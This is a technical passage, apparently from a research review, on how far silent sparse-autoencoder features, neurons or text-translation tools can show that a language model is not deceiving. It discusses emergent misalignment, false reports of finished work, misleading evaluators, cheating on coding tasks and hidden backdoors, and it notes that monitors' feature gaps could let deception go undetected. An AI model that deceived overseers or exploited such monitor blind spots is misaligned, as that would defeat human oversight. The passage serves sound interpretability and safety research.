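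With so many pairs of replies, even a small difference is statistically significant. For the stock-phrase feature, the reported p-value implies a gap of only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If its activity followed a bell curve in both groups, its AUROC would be below 0.6. The other feature already differed between the two kinds of reply before the model was trained to deceive, by about half as much as it did afterward. Both features look more like markers of an evasive style than of concealment, and a model that concealed something in plain language might activate neither.

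### The toxic persona feature

The strongest case for a single feature comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Training GPT-4o to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, can make it malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank.

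To find the cause, the researchers ran 44 prompts likely to provoke bad behaviour through the model before and after fine-tuning, and compared the average activity of each of the 2.1 million features in an SAE. They then steered with each of the 1,000 features that looked most promising, adding a multiple of its direction to every token's activation. Ten of these features strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

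This is good evidence of influence, but steering changes a direction in the activation rather than the feature's own activity. Subtracting the direction removes it whether it came from the tracked feature, a narrower feature or the reconstruction error. The experiment could therefore succeed on replies where the toxic persona feature was inactive.

The feature's performance as a detector is stronger evidence that it covers the concept. The increase in its average activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across all the kinds of training data compared. Wang and colleagues had ranked the features using models trained on obviously wrong advice, but this feature also detected misalignment in models trained on subtly wrong advice and insecure code. The average increase on a single prompt could be enough to separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

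The feature also sometimes gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or bad health advice, it was already noticeably more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

On this evidence, the feature catches 100% of misaligned models, but it could catch a much smaller share of misaligned replies. Suppose it fired on 30% of a misaligned model's replies and 2% of an aligned model's. Over 44 prompts, it would fire about 13 times for the first model and once for the second, which would make them easy to tell apart, but it would still miss most of the bad replies. Such a feature could help a developer decide whether to release a fine-tuned model, but it would not be reliable enough for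 checking one important conversation.

It does not cover every kind of misbehaviour either. The other nine features matter in different ways:

| Feature | Training data that activates it most | Behaviour that steering with it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | All the misaligned models | More illegal recommendations, but no more factual errors |
| Sarcasm and satire | Obviously wrong advice | Factual errors |
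| Sarcasm in fiction | Obviously wrong advice | Satirical or absurd answers |
| Understatement | Subtly wrong advice | Misalignment in general |

Wang and colleagues also measured how often each misaligned model showed different kinds of bad behaviour, and no model's profile matched that of any single feature. The directions of the main features were more alike than those of random features but clearly distinct. Someone who concluded that a model will not give false advice because its toxic persona feature did not activate would therefore be relying on the wrong feature.

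The researchers describe their setting as relatively easy. They already knew what behaviour to look for, could readily provoke it, and compared a model before and after brief fine-tuning. A feature for an unknown behaviour in a model trained for months would be harder to find.

### Blocking the features behind misalignment

If a set of features covered everything that produces emergent misalignment, preventing those features from growing should prevent the misalignment for good. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a similar search to find 20 features at layer 20 that could both cause and repair misalignment, then added a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

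loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, f_k − f_k,base)²

Here f_k is the activity of feature k in the model being fine-tuned, and f_k,base is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same token. If a feature's activity is 0.2 in the original model and 0.5 in the fine-tuned one, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum. If its activity falls to 0.1 instead, it adds nothing. For features whose activity falls as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to decreases instead. A larger λ blocks the features more strongly.

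Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40% on prompts that weren't used to choose the features. A moderate penalty on the 20 chosen features cut this to 21%, and a very strong one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same features also worked for bad advice on other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% while adding less than three percentage points of incoherent answers, and the models still learned to give bad advice on the subject they were trained on.

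These features matter. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activity had changed most, did not have the same effect. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment fell further as they penalised more features, so no single feature accounted for the whole effect.

All 20 features together didn't capture the whole concept either. The results above come from one pass through the training data. When the researchers continued for several more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations: the features' meanings might have drifted, later layers might have learned to work around the block, or misalignment might have arisen through other routes at or before layer 20.

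The evidence suggests that misalignment returned because the original 20 blocked features left out others at layer 20 that can also produce it. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, so there was no sign of drift. Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after the 20th, so it did not depend on changes in those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token, which places its source at that layer or earlier. A new search then found more features at layer 20 that could steer the model towards misalignment. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment consistently lower over repeated training.

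The penalty applies to the training text, so the original features may still have risen on the test prompts and caused some of the returning misalignment. Still, the new features suggest that the first search missed part of what can produce the behaviour. The 93% reduction did not reveal this because training had not yet pushed the model hard enough to use the alternatives.

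## Do newer autoencoders or other units of analysis close the gaps?

Some of these shortfalls come from how researchers train SAEs, so a better training method could reduce them. The best-tested change is to train several nested dictionaries.

### Nested dictionaries

An ordinary SAE rebuilds each activation once, using its whole dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced one that rebuilds it several times, with more features available each time. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary held the first 2,048 features. The larger ones held the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all 65,536. For each activation x, training works like this:

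1. The encoder computes every feature's activity once, and a BatchTopK rule sets most of them to zero.
2. The decoder makes five reconstructions, one from each dictionary.
3. The loss adds up the five squared errors.

L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum runs over the five dictionary sizes. (The full loss also has a term that revives dead features.)

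This penalizes absorption. If the S feature that didn't fire on "short" is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" feature is only in a larger one, the smallest dictionary has no other feature to supply the S direction. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has length 1, the smallest dictionary's squared reconstruction error is 1 when the S feature fires and 2 when it doesn't.

Bussmann and colleagues found the expected pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had separate features for Lily and Sue, but its general feature for female words still fired on both names.

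On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs using the first-letter tests from SAEBench. With 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This design greatly reduces absorption and splitting, though training took about 50% longer. It also slightly increases the reconstruction error, so it doesn't help capture concepts that are in that error.

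Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight measures when L0 was between 40 and 200, but often had no advantage above 200. Plain ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best on the measure closest to coverage, a probe on the single best feature. Most scores on that measure fall in a narrow range, so it separates SAEs poorly, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the SAE with the least absorption has the best individual features.

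Nesting also protects a feature only from being absorbed by features added in larger dictionaries. Two features added at the same stage appear in all the same reconstructions, so one can still absorb the other. Deception in general may be common enough to get a feature among the first 2,048, but a feature for an AI system misleading its testers would more likely be among the last 34,816, where nesting doesn't protect it from the other features in that group.

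### Feature hedging

The inner dictionaries are small, which causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when an SAE has too few features for two correlated concepts, it mixes some of one into the feature for the other.

The parent and child concepts from the absorption proof show why. The parent appears alone on 20% of tokens and with the child on 5%. If an SAE has only one feature, with its encoder row equal to its decoder direction, pointing that feature exactly along the parent reconstructs the parent perfectly but always misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the feature about 13 degrees towards the child makes reconstruction slightly worse when the parent is alone but improves it by much more when both are present, so the average error falls to 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on these frequencies,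 the child's share of the feature was about a quarter of the parent's, which is very close to this optimal tilt.

Any correlation between two concepts can cause hedging, even if neither concept implies the other. If the correlation is negative, the feature for one concept includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging when the correlation is weak and positive, because mixing in a positive amount makes the feature fire more often, which the penalty discourages. Mixing in a negative amount doesn't make the feature fire more often, so the penalty doesn't prevent it.

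Negative mixtures are the more worrying kind for claims that rely on a feature being inactive. Suppose deception is rare in technical writing, and a small dictionary has a feature for deception but none for technical writing. The deception feature might then include −0.3 of the technical direction, which would weaken its response to deception in technical text. If a coding assistant lies about its test results, with deception at strength 1 and technical content at strength 2, the feature's activation is about 0.4 instead of 1.

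Absorption and hedging pull in opposite directions as the dictionary grows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Which concepts have features | Both | Only one |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Effect on the tracked feature | Silent on some instances | Readings shift with other concepts |

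Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 new features to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, their directions should shift as training removes those parts. The researchers subtracted the shift expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, and it never reached zero, even with 65,536. In one case they added a single feature, which came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to stylesheets.

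A Matryoshka SAE contains several small dictionaries, so it has less absorption but more hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the inner reconstructions less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds some, so the two effects can cancel out with the right weights. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction gave almost perfect features.

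On Gemma 2 2B, they used five dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 features and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger, so the smallest counted about a third as much as the largest. This weighting did better than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on splitting and sparse probing, and absorption stayed low. But the best weight differs between concepts, and they show that one weight cannot always fix every pair. They suggest learning a weight for each feature but leave this to future work.

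### The wrong L0

An SAE with a large enough dictionary can also hedge if it is allowed too few active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* on artificial activations built from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present in each activation. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 concepts. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct.

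The mixed features were better at reconstructing activations, which is what the SAE was trained to do. At an L0 of 5, their average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true directions. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, which in this case would have led them to reject a perfect dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct features even if it starts with them.

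Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, but the average similarity between pairs of features is an indirect sign. It should rise when L0 is wrong, because features that contain pieces of the same concepts point in more similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell much below 200, and sparse probes did best at about 200. Many public SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100.

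This is a good reason to distrust very sparse SAEs, but an L0 of 200 is not a safe setting for every purpose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, and some of their probes used 16 features, so the best L0 for a single feature may differ. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests. In first-letter tests by Zhang and colleagues, an L0 of 160 nearly eliminated absorption but made the main features much less precise.

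There may be no single correct L0 for all features. At an L0 of 750, some features in Gemma 2 2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that L0 was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, performed better at high L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe another design, Approximate Feature Activation, which chooses the number of active features separately for each input. It assumes that the true features are as close to perpendicular as possible. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, so the SAE can keep adding features until their combined length roughly matches the activation's. Letting L0 vary in this way could reduce the error on complicated inputs, but the method seems to activate many more features than researchers usually consider practical.

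### Selecting features by their effect on the model

None of these changes ensures that two training runs find the same features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) addresses this by keeping the features that contribute most to the model's output and retraining the rest.

A feature's score on each token is its activity multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's prediction loss to the feature's direction. Its overall score is a high percentile of these values, such as the 99th. After each training run, the method keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score in the innermost dictionary. It copies only their encoder rows into the next run and starts everything else from random values. After seven runs on Gemma 2 2B, 197 features had been kept in both of the last two selections. New SAEs built around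 these features did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures.

This makes a small part of the dictionary more reproducible, but probably not the part a safety argument needs. If the 99th percentile is computed over all the sampled tokens, any feature that fires on fewer than 1% of them scores zero. A feature for a rare kind of misconduct would never be selected, however strongly it affected the model when it fired.

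In November 2026, the survey by Barez and colleagues still listed absorption, splitting and instability across seeds among the main failure modes of SAEs. Better designs have considerably reduced absorption and splitting in existing tests, which mostly concern spelling. They have helped much less with concepts that have no feature and with information left in the reconstruction error.

### Single neurons

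Using the model's own neurons would avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to train a dictionary. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running activation:

MLP output = Σ a_i w_i

Here a_i is the activity of neuron i, which can be negative, and w_i is its vector. The equation resembles an SAE's decoder but has no error term. It also gives the same result for everyone who studies the model, whatever their training data or random seed. But it describes only what the MLP adds to the activation, and other parts of the model, such as attention, also contribute.

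If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, neurons are a practical alternative to autoencoder features. Cammarata estimated that only about 7% of neuron responses have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how strong a response has to be to count, and on what counts as one function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper also reports that some neurons have several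 unrelated functions.

These results measure how well people can describe a neuron, but a neuron that is easy to describe may not cover the whole concept. Random text is also an easy comparison. Hardly any random passage contains a lie, so the description "deception" would score well even if it were far too broad. Descriptions were less accurate for a neuron's weaker responses than for its strongest ones. When a concept activates a neuron only slightly, an inactivity claim depends on those weaker responses.

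Neurons can also divide a concept between them. In Cammarata's image models, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. This is very similar to feature splitting, but it happens in the model itself. Facts can be spread over many neurons too. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of them represent something related to it.

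Larger models seem to use more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Many of these neurons may be unrelated to a given concept, but a larger model still has more neurons that could encode part of it.

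Labels are a problem here as well. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description is based on the texts that activate it and doesn't mention John, so someone searching the descriptions for that name would miss it. Shone and Dunlap recommend looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it, which would help with the same problem in SAE features.

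*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) has the most relevant results for safety work. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions, their strongest examples and what they add to the output, without any labelled training data. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The pattern is much the same for SAE features, which can provide good leads but are worse detectors than probes.

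Analyzing neurons instead of features avoids the need for a dictionary and the error in reconstructing what the MLP adds, but it doesn't ensure that any single neuron covers a concept. If a model represents deception across 50 neurons, tracking one of them is no safer than tracking one of 50 features.

### Translating activations into text

Another approach translates the whole activation into words instead of using fixed units. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, represents an activation as a small set of words for concepts that the model is using but may not have included in its output. Other tools use a language model to describe the activation or answer questions about it.

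Anthropic's interpretability team is moving in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved harder to achieve than translating its activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

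A text description has two advantages over a single feature: it can combine information from many features or neurons, and nobody has to guess in advance which unit will respond to a new kind of deception. Feature splitting therefore matters less. If a model's deception involves three features with different labels, a good description could still describe it as deception.

But a safety argument would still need a coverage premise. It would depend on the text mentioning deception whenever the model deceives someone, rather than on a feature firing. The tool could miss the concept, describe it too vaguely or mention only other concepts in the same activation. The share of deceptive cases in which the text mentions deception therefore matters just as a feature's coverage does.

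The Jacobian lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to its developers, whom Viswanath quotes in a forum comment. As with reconstruction error, this doesn't mean that it misses nine tenths of the concepts. Viswanath also split the directions for several concepts into a part that is readable with the lens and a part that isn't, and added each part to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When Viswanath added the unreadable part, the model denied noticing anything, but its behaviour was still affected. This is an informal result from one model, but it suggests that a concept can influence a model without appearing in the lens's output or in the model's own account. Viswanath could read the part that the lens missed with another of Anthropic's text tools, so two tools may miss different things.

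## What must be shown before a silent feature can support a claim of absence?

A feature's inactivity multiplies the odds that its concept is present by (1 − r)/(1 − q), where r is the feature's coverage and q its false-alarm rate, so a safety argument has to supply a value for r and evidence for it. Each way in which a concept can escape the feature calls for its own measurement:

| How the concept escapes | What to measure | Main cost |
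|---|---|---|
| The feature misses some instances | Coverage on labelled examples, for each kind of instance | Examples are scarce and hard to label |
| Other features carry part of the concept | Coverage of a group, enlarged until it stops improving | More false alarms |
| The dictionary lacks the concept or divides it | Coverage in dictionaries of other widths and seeds | Several SAEs to train |
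| The concept is in the reconstruction error | A probe on the whole activation, and the size of the error on the relevant inputs | Labels, and a probe that may learn the wrong cue |

Coverage on labelled examples is the only measurement essential to every claim of absence, because it includes every miss, whatever the cause. The other measurements help to explain and reduce the misses.

### Measuring coverage

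Researchers measure coverage by collecting examples of the concept without looking at the feature, fixing a threshold, and counting the examples on which the feature's activation exceeds it. They should choose the feature and threshold on one set of examples and measure coverage on another, because a large dictionary will contain features that fit any small set by chance. Chanin and colleagues held out 20% of their words for this purpose.

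Researchers also have to decide which tokens to measure. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues tried the highest activity anywhere in the prompt and the activity at the token that ends the user's turn. The two worked about equally well, probably because the model gathers information about the request at that last token. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, which tested a model with a hidden objective, found a difference between the two kinds of reply only when it measured activity in the reply alone.

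Nobody knows where in a long reply a lie would show up, so using the feature's highest activation over the whole reply is the safer choice, though it produces more false alarms. A feature that fires by mistake on one token in 10,000 will fire by mistake somewhere in about 18% of replies that are 2,000 tokens long.

The choice of SAE matters too. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that those with a low L0 tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low coverage, while those with a high L0 tended to have features with low precision and high coverage. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and no SAE matched a linear probe. But F1 weights precision and coverage equally, and a claim of absence depends mostly on coverage. The best SAE for such a claim may therefore have a higher L0 than the one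 with the best F1.

### What a sample can establish

Suppose a feature fires on all 300 examples in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that the test leaves plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the feature fires on all 300 examples of the concept in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of such cases. With 100 examples the bound is 3%, and with 30 it is 9.5%.

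If the feature instead misses 20 examples out of 100, its measured coverage is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of 71% to 87%. If it also raises few false alarms, its inactivity multiplies the odds that the concept is present by between 0.13 and 0.29.

Both calculations assume that the examples are independent. Researchers often get hundreds of examples by having a language model vary a few templates. If 300 lies come from ten templates, and the feature responds the same way to every lie from a given template, the sample contains only ten independent tests. The bound on the miss rate is then 26% instead of 1%.

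A single figure for coverage can also hide large differences between kinds of deception. With invented numbers, the 100 examples might break down like this:

| Kind of deception | Examples | Caught | Coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told on instruction | 60 | 57 | 95% | 86–98% |
| False reports of finished work | 30 | 21 | 70% | 52–83% |
| Misleading an evaluator | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6–51% |
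| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 71–87% |

Overall coverage is 80% only because most of the examples are instructed lies, which are the easiest to produce. If 80% of a deployed model's deceptions were attempts to mislead evaluators, and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, coverage would be about 33%.

We can't estimate from a sample how often the feature detects a kind of deception that the sample leaves out. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which examples are drawn, but not for drawing them from the wrong population. Suppose the feature caught all 300 examples, but 30% of the model's actual deceptions are of a kind not in the sample. The feature could catch all of those or none of them, so its true coverage could be anywhere from about 69% to 100%. Another thousand examples of the kinds already sampled would barely change that range.

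Researchers can get some idea of how well a feature covers unknown kinds of a concept by leaving out one known kind at a time. They choose the feature and threshold using the other kinds, then measure what share of the left-out examples the feature detects. If that share is much lower than for the other kinds, they have little reason to expect good coverage of kinds they haven't thought of. If it stays high, the result is encouraging, but an unknown kind may differ more from the known ones than they do from each other.

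### Why examples of a model's own deception are scarce

A false statement should be labelled deceptive only if the model represented the truth and produced the falsehood anyway, which people can rarely establish from the text. Instructed lies avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what the model was told to do, but they may differ from uninstructed ones.

There may be no natural examples of a concept's most dangerous forms. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) outlines hypothetical safety cases for models capable of serious harm. One is based on interpretability and relies on "features of high concern", such as a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features fire more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

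Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. By design they almost never fire in ordinary use, while an SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training data. Goldowsky-Dill considered several other sources of examples:

- The developer could train the SAE on an earlier version of the model, before safety training, and hope that the features still work afterwards.
- The model could read transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. Its activations while reading may differ from those it would have while acting.
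- Researchers could instruct the model to misbehave, but a developer doesn't want a model that will take catastrophic actions even on instruction.
- Researchers could alter the model's activations to make it misbehave, though it is unclear whether features learned this way would carry over to the unaltered model.

The problem is easier for behaviour that is harmless in some settings. A model may lie freely in a party game or when role-playing a dishonest car salesman, which gives researchers plenty of examples. A feature learned from these might also fire when the model vouches for code in which it has hidden a backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to conclude that this kind of transfer is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident in it.

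Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, provide examples with known labels. Researchers can fairly easily make one that misbehaves when its input contains a trigger, but making a realistic one that schemes on its own initiative is much harder. A feature that detects the first kind may miss the second.

### Enlarging the group

When one feature misses too much, researchers can track several. They rank the candidates and add them to a k-sparse probe one at a time until the probe stops improving. Chanin and colleagues tried up to 15 features. Smith and colleagues tried up to 50 and got similar results whether they ranked features by the difference in average activity between positive and negative examples or by their weights in a penalised probe.

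The usual rule for when to stop adding features to a group can miss rare kinds of deception. Suppose a group has perfect precision and 95% coverage, and one more feature would catch a kind that makes up another 2% of the examples. Adding it would raise F1 from 0.974 to 0.985, but Chanin and colleagues require an improvement of 0.03, so the feature would be left out. Running the test separately for each kind of deception avoids this.

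Choosing the group of features by label is also risky. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. Features with harmless descriptions could still be contributing to deception.

A larger group of features produces more false alarms. If each of 20 features fires by mistake on 1% of honest transcripts, independently of the others, at least one will fire on 18% of them. Out of 10,000 honest transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 1,800 instead of 100. The extra false alarms hardly weaken the evidence from transcripts where nothing fires. At 98% coverage, inactivity multiplies the odds by 0.024 instead of 0.020. But reviewers who can't read 1,800 transcripts will raise the thresholds, which will reduce coverage.

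Combining features in a rule can also limit false alarms. A reply to Goldowsky-Dill in defence of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern is an open problem. It suggested raising the alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would remove many false alarms from stories, but it would also miss real plans when the fiction features wrongly fire. If the intent feature catches 90% of real plans and the fiction features wrongly fire on 20% of those, the rule catches only 72%. A safety case must report the coverage of the whole rule it uses.

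### Repeating the test with other dictionaries

A result from one SAE may depend on its width or random seed. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the share of features that recur across seeds as well as the reconstruction error. For an inactivity claim, it is more useful to repeat the whole procedure by choosing a group of features in each SAE, measuring its coverage on the same labelled examples and reporting the range. If coverage is 80% with one seed and 45% with another, the first figure depends heavily on the seed.

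Tracking groups from two dictionaries can also raise coverage, but the gain depends on how much their misses overlap. Two groups that each cover 80% of cases would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, and 20% if the misses were identical. SAEs trained on the same activations probably share many misses, so researchers need to measure their combined coverage.

The comparison is also useful on the inputs the safety argument is about, which have no labels. If one dictionary's group of features fires on a transcript and another's doesn't, somebody should read the transcript. The main expense is training the extra SAEs, which few outside the large developers could afford for a large model.

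### Reading the whole activation

A linear probe with direction c reads the whole activation, including the reconstruction error. Running one on the same inputs as the tracked feature shows where the two disagree. If the probe's score is high but the tracked feature is inactive, and no other active feature contributes much along c, the signal is probably in the reconstruction error.

Probes need labelled examples and can learn the wrong cue, which is why Smith and colleagues included harmless prompts that contained harmful text. For deception, the equivalent examples would include honest reports about fraud and accurate statements that the tests passed. A low probe score, like a silent feature, can support a claim of absence only if the share of cases the probe detects has been measured. Probes trained on one kind of lie have missed nearly all lies of another kind.

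Reconstruction error should be measured on the inputs that matter. An SAE might leave 20% of the variance unexplained on web text and 35% on transcripts of a coding agent, and only the second figure is relevant to a claim about the agent. With a probe, researchers can also compute c·error, the error's contribution to the probe's score. If the probe's threshold is 0.5 and c·error never exceeds 0.05 on the transcripts, the error contains little of what the probe detects, even if it is large overall. The error could still contain a form of deception that the probe doesn't detect.

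### Three ways to word the same result

Suppose researchers have run a deception feature on 12,000 transcripts and found nothing worrying. They could report:

1. "The model did not deceive anyone."
2. "The deception feature was inactive."
3. "We read feature 20,417 of a 65,536-feature SAE (layer 20, L0 of 80, seed 1) on every token of the model's replies in 12,000 coding transcripts. It exceeded its threshold of 0.5 in 14 transcripts, all of which reviewers judged honest. Its highest reading in the others was 0.46. On 100 labelled deceptions not used to choose it, the same threshold caught 57 of 60 instructed lies, 21 of 30 false reports of finished work and 2 of 10 attempts to mislead an evaluator. We had no examples of deception spread over several conversations. The SAE left 27% of the variance in the transcripts unexplained."

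"The model did not deceive anyone" is a claim about behaviour. It would justify relying on everything the model said in those transcripts, but a silent feature supports it only if that feature covers 100% of deception. Researchers who want to make this claim also need other evidence, such as checks of the model's work.

"The deception feature was inactive" is a claim about an SAE and doesn't by itself justify any conclusion about deception. Other researchers can't check it without an activation threshold and a set of inputs.

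The scoped version lets readers work out how much the result should change their minds about each kind of deception. One conclusion concerns a single transcript on which the feature stayed below the threshold. Another concerns the whole collection. If the collection contained N deceptive transcripts of a kind that the feature covers at rate r, the chance that it missed them all would be (1 − r)ᴺ. The last column gives the largest N for which this chance is at least 5%:

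| Kind of deception | Effect on the odds for one transcript | Deceptive transcripts that could plausibly all have escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Lies told on instruction | × 0.05 | 1 |
| False reports of finished work | × 0.30 | 2 |
| Misleading an evaluator | × 0.80 | 13 |
| Spread over several conversations | Unknown | Any number |

Even a feature with 20% coverage can therefore make it unlikely that a behaviour is common, although it is weak evidence about any one transcript. These numbers hold only if the measured coverage is exact and the misses are independent. If coverage for misleading an evaluator is at the bottom of its interval, the feature could have missed about 50 such transcripts. If the feature always misses one version of the behaviour, it could have missed any number of transcripts of that version.

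Barez and colleagues recommend similar wording for claims about circuits. They suggest that researchers state what fraction of the model they examined, and say that they found no deception circuit among the components with the highest 10% of attribution scores, instead of saying that none exists.

Detailed wording could also help attackers. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor uses may construct inputs that avoid activating those features. A developer could leave the feature's number and its known gaps out of the public version and give them to reviewers. Anthropic does something similar in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It redacts other sensitive details from the public version but makes them available to an internal stress-testing team and will show them to some outside reviewers.

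A scoped claim also goes out of date. If a feature stops tracking its concept, it gives low readings that look the same as those it would give if the concept were absent. Developers would need to measure coverage again whenever the model changes or people start using it for something new.

### What published safety cases say about coverage

In published safety-case work, the calls for red-team tests come closest to stating a coverage premise. Grosse's sketch includes games in which one team tries to build a misaligned model that misbehaves in a specific context without the interpretability tests detecting it. The share of these models that the tests caught would measure coverage, counted in models instead of transcripts. The sketch is hypothetical, and Grosse says none of the three safety cases fully deals with sabotage. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise says that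 a safety case using interpretability only to detect misalignment would need a red team or other evidence to support its accuracy.

In reports on actual models, developers use interpretability more loosely, as one source of reassurance among several. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's summary, one of Anthropic's main claims is that its assessment, which drew partly on interpretability, "found no evidence of" dangerous misalignment. This is more careful than saying that the model is aligned, but how reassuring it is depends on how likely the assessment was to find evidence of such misalignment if it existed. Claims that something is present, such as Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive, require the relevant features or other signals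 to be specific, but not to catch every case.

In its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by what it calls a limited amount of work on the internals of recent models. A related method suppresses the model's awareness of being tested to see whether it then behaves worse. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably reveal misalignment that appears only in situations the model takes to be real.

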